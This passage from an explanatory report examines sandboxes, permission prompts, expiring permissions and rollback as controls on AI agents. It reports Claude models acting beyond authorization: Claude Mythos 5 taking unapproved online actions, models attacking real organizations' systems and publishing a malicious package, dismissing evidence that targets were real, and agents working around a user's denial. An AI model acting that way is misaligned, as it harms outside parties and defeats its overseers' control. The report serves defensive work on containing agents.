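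Sandlock passed all ten of Wang and Zheng's checks, which included attempts to read a forbidden file and contact a forbidden address. The checks show that the rules work as written, but not that the sandbox would withstand a skilled attacker. Wang and Zheng leave kernel flaws out of scope and recommend running hostile programs in a virtual machine, which has its own kernel.

### A coding agent's default limits

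Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a built-in sandbox that is off by default. When a user turns it on, it covers the commands that the agent runs and, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains, any programs those commands start. It does not cover the agent's own file-editing tools or its connections to outside tools. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore advises users to put the whole agent in a container or virtual machine if they want it to work unattended without permission prompts.

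By default, sandboxed commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. They can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain passwords, unless the user blocks this. They can't contact any internet domain until the user, a saved rule or an automatic reviewer allows it.

The limits on files and networks depend on each other. Anthropic warns that without network limits, an agent could send out private files, and without file limits, it could alter the system to gain network access. A boundary is reliable only if the agent can't change it, so the sandbox also stops commands from editing the agent's own settings, even inside the project folder. Such an edit might give the agent more access later.

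Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Many users rely on permission prompts instead.

### Do people read permission prompts?

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that people approve them without reading them.

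The website Hyrax reports that in a test with dangerous commands, Anthropic's testers stopped only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier stopped 89%, and its rate didn't fall during the session. But the classifier also judges one action at a time. If its misses were independent, there would be a 69% chance that at least one of ten dangerous commands would get through.

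Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. But they may reject some plans that they dislike without finding them dangerous.

Poor review also contributes to actual damage. In the study of file mishaps, user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. People are more likely to report runs that went wrong, so these figures don't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

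A user who turns off prompts may still be watching the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be monitoring the run as a whole instead of checking each action.

Even a careful refusal may not prevent the result the user objects to. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software workers make these decisions, points out that agents look for another way to finish a task after a user denies a request. This is useful if the user objected only to the method, but not if they objected to the result.

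### Permissions that outlast their purpose

Even a user who reads every prompt can approve permissions that are risky in combination. Suppose a bookkeeping agent gets permission to read payroll records in the morning and to email an outside accountant in the afternoon. Each request is reasonable, but if the first permission is still active, the agent can email everyone's salary to the accountant. Ten active permissions make 45 possible pairs, and the user never gets a prompt to approve a pair.

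Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, studies permissions that remain after the reason for them has ended. The proposed system, PORTICO, makes them temporary:

1. Before the task, someone writes down which files and commands the agent may use at first, which extra permissions it may request, and what it may never do.
2. When the agent requests a listed extra permission, PORTICO issues a temporary pass for that file or service and that use.
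3. A trusted event, such as a successful test that PORTICO ran itself, cancels the pass. The agent can't keep it by claiming that it still needs it.
4. PORTICO rejects any later use of the pass before it has an effect.

To test step 4, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that gave the same permissions at the same times but never canceled them. The agent could reuse an old permission in all ten runs without cancellation and in none with it. In six further cases, a model was told to misuse an old permission to change files, alter a project's version history or contact an outside server. It succeeded in all six without cancellation and in none with it.

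The next table shows two larger tests. The first placed tempting but forbidden resources within the agent's reach, and the second included many tasks that required extra permissions.

| System | Runs with a forbidden effect, first test | Tasks completed, second test |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 100% | 97% |
| Fixed list of permitted tools and paths | 82% | 97% |
| Simple sandbox | 86% | 97% |
| PORTICO without extra permissions | 0% | 21% |
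| PORTICO with temporary permissions | 0% | 87% |

The simple sandbox did badly because many forbidden files were inside its boundary. PORTICO's zeros are less surprising than they look, since the same written rules controlled the agent and defined which effects were forbidden. These results show that the system enforces its rules, but not that people will write good ones.

The tests also don't measure how often old permissions cause harm in ordinary work. On 14 tasks from real software projects, every system, including the one with full access, completed every task without a forbidden effect. Cancelling permissions reduced the number of completed runs in additional tests on real projects, where PORTICO completed 31 of 42 and the version without cancellation completed all 42. Some permissions ended too early, and some agents didn't ask for them again.

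Revoking a permission doesn't erase what the agent has already learned. If it has read salaries, keeping them out of later emails still requires either a rule like Schneider's, which forbids sending messages after reading a file, or separate stages like Sandlock's.

When a user approves a new internet domain in Claude Code, the permission normally lasts for the session, but the user can also choose to save it for future sessions. In auto mode, where a classifier replaces most prompts, an approved domain is available only to the command that requested it.

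### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint makes the state inside a sandbox recoverable. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's files and running programs and tracks its changes to remote services. Its snapshot operation saves the current state, rollback returns to a saved one, and fork starts a separate copy so the agent can try an alternative.

Local and remote changes have to be undone together. If an agent corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report about the corrections, restoring only the local files would remove the report but leave the corrections in place.

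Many remote services can't restore an earlier state themselves, so Planarian prepares a compensating action for each change. It saves a database row's old values before the agent changes them, and it records which rows the agent adds. A rollback restores the old values and deletes the added rows, starting with the latest change. If Planarian can't prepare a compensating action for a request, it rejects the request before it takes effect.

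After a rollback, the agent keeps its memory of the failed attempt, and Planarian describes the restored state to it. Otherwise the agent might repeat the mistake or rely on a file that no longer exists.

Guo and colleagues measured the extra time by replaying recorded runs. They compared Planarian, which mostly saves only what has changed, with a system that makes a full copy every time.

| Tasks | Extra time with Planarian | Extra time with full copies |
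|---|---|---|
| 9 system-administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
| 16 software-building tasks | Under 3% | 59% |
| 50 tasks with a remote database | 3% | – |

The overhead is low partly because Planarian takes many snapshots while the agent waits for its language model. With a faster model, less of the snapshot work would fit into that waiting time.

Rollback can also improve an agent's performance. In Mario, an agent that could return to an earlier point after dying scored 15 times as much as one that couldn't. In two other games, it scored 1.4 times as much. Some of the improvement came from taking snapshots, which raised the score even when the agent didn't use them, perhaps by changing the game's timing.

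Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else changes the same remote data during the run. Suppose an agent changes a customer's balance from $100 to $150, and someone else then corrects it to $170. Restoring the saved value of $100 to undo the agent's change would also erase that correction. Guo and colleagues' compensating actions also cover only database operations so far.

Checking a whole action before it starts can prevent some damage that would otherwise need a rollback. In Zhao, Xu and colleagues' *LACUNA* (2026), an agent writes each action as a short program, and a compiler checks all of it before any line runs. If the compiler finds an error in the last line, the earlier lines haven't changed anything yet. On a web-research benchmark, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the programs. The compiler catches faults such as a missing tool or the wrong type of data, but a program that passes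 can still enter the wrong amount in a ledger.

### What rollback can't undo

Restoring a snapshot can't undo an agent's effects on people and computers outside the sandbox. If the agent sent a message or a payment, the recipient may have already read the message or spent the money. Deleting a published software package doesn't remove it from computers that have already installed it. A correction, refund or deletion may reduce the harm, but it doesn't restore the earlier state.

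Delaying such actions is safer than trying to reverse them. Sandlock can hold file changes until someone accepts or discards them, but it can't hold network requests. Wang and Zheng propose also holding outgoing web requests until someone accepts the agent's work. That could work for a payment that isn't urgent, but not for a request whose answer the agent needs before it can continue.

### Drift inside the boundary

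All the document damage in DELEGATE-52 could have happened inside a perfect sandbox, because the agents were supposed to edit those documents. A sandboxed bookkeeping agent that can write to a ledger can also raise the ledger's balance by 1% seventy times.

The end of a run is a good time to check for this kind of drift. If the sandbox has held back the agent's changes, a reviewer can compare the final files with the originals before accepting the changes. The reviewer would then see a doubled balance instead of seventy small edits.

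This still depends on careful review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers' early and late decisions on code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into their comments. Approval of human programmers' code fell over the same period. Better code from the agents could explain part of the rise, but Yu and colleagues think habit and a growing workload fit the overall pattern better. An automatic comparison with an independent record, such as a bank statement, doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention.

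### Harm through permitted channels

An agent that is allowed to contact a service can misuse it without crossing the sandbox's boundary. A list of permitted domains controls where data goes, but usually not what the agent sends or asks the service to do. Sandlock can reduce this risk by letting an agent read from a web service but not change anything there. But if an agent's job is to send payments, the dangerous action and the useful one may be the same kind of request.

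Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident that year during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly did things online that nobody had authorized. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Complete isolation would have prevented the actions, but it would also have removed that access.

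### A boundary that nobody enforced

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The models were taking tests in which they had to break into a fictional target. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

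One model published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Another recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. A third eventually realized it was attacking real systems and stopped. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the incident, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by chance.

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. The instructions described a boundary, but nothing enforced it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for the written rules many agents receive, which influence what a model does but can't block an action.

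The false description may have made the incidents more likely, because it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation. But it can't fully explain them. Anthropic found that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. With the malicious package, clearer evidence barely changed the model's behavior until the evidence was unambiguous. In a later simulated version of the test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

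Such failures can be hard to find by watching runs. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic initially reviewed. Testing the boundary directly is much easier. Claude Code's documentation suggests asking the agent to create a file outside its permitted folders and checking that the attempt fails. A similar test of the network connection would probably have revealed the configuration error before the models started.

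A sandbox can also fail to start. Claude Code then runs commands without it by default, but users can set the program to exit instead. Sandlock does not run if the operating system lacks the protections it needs.
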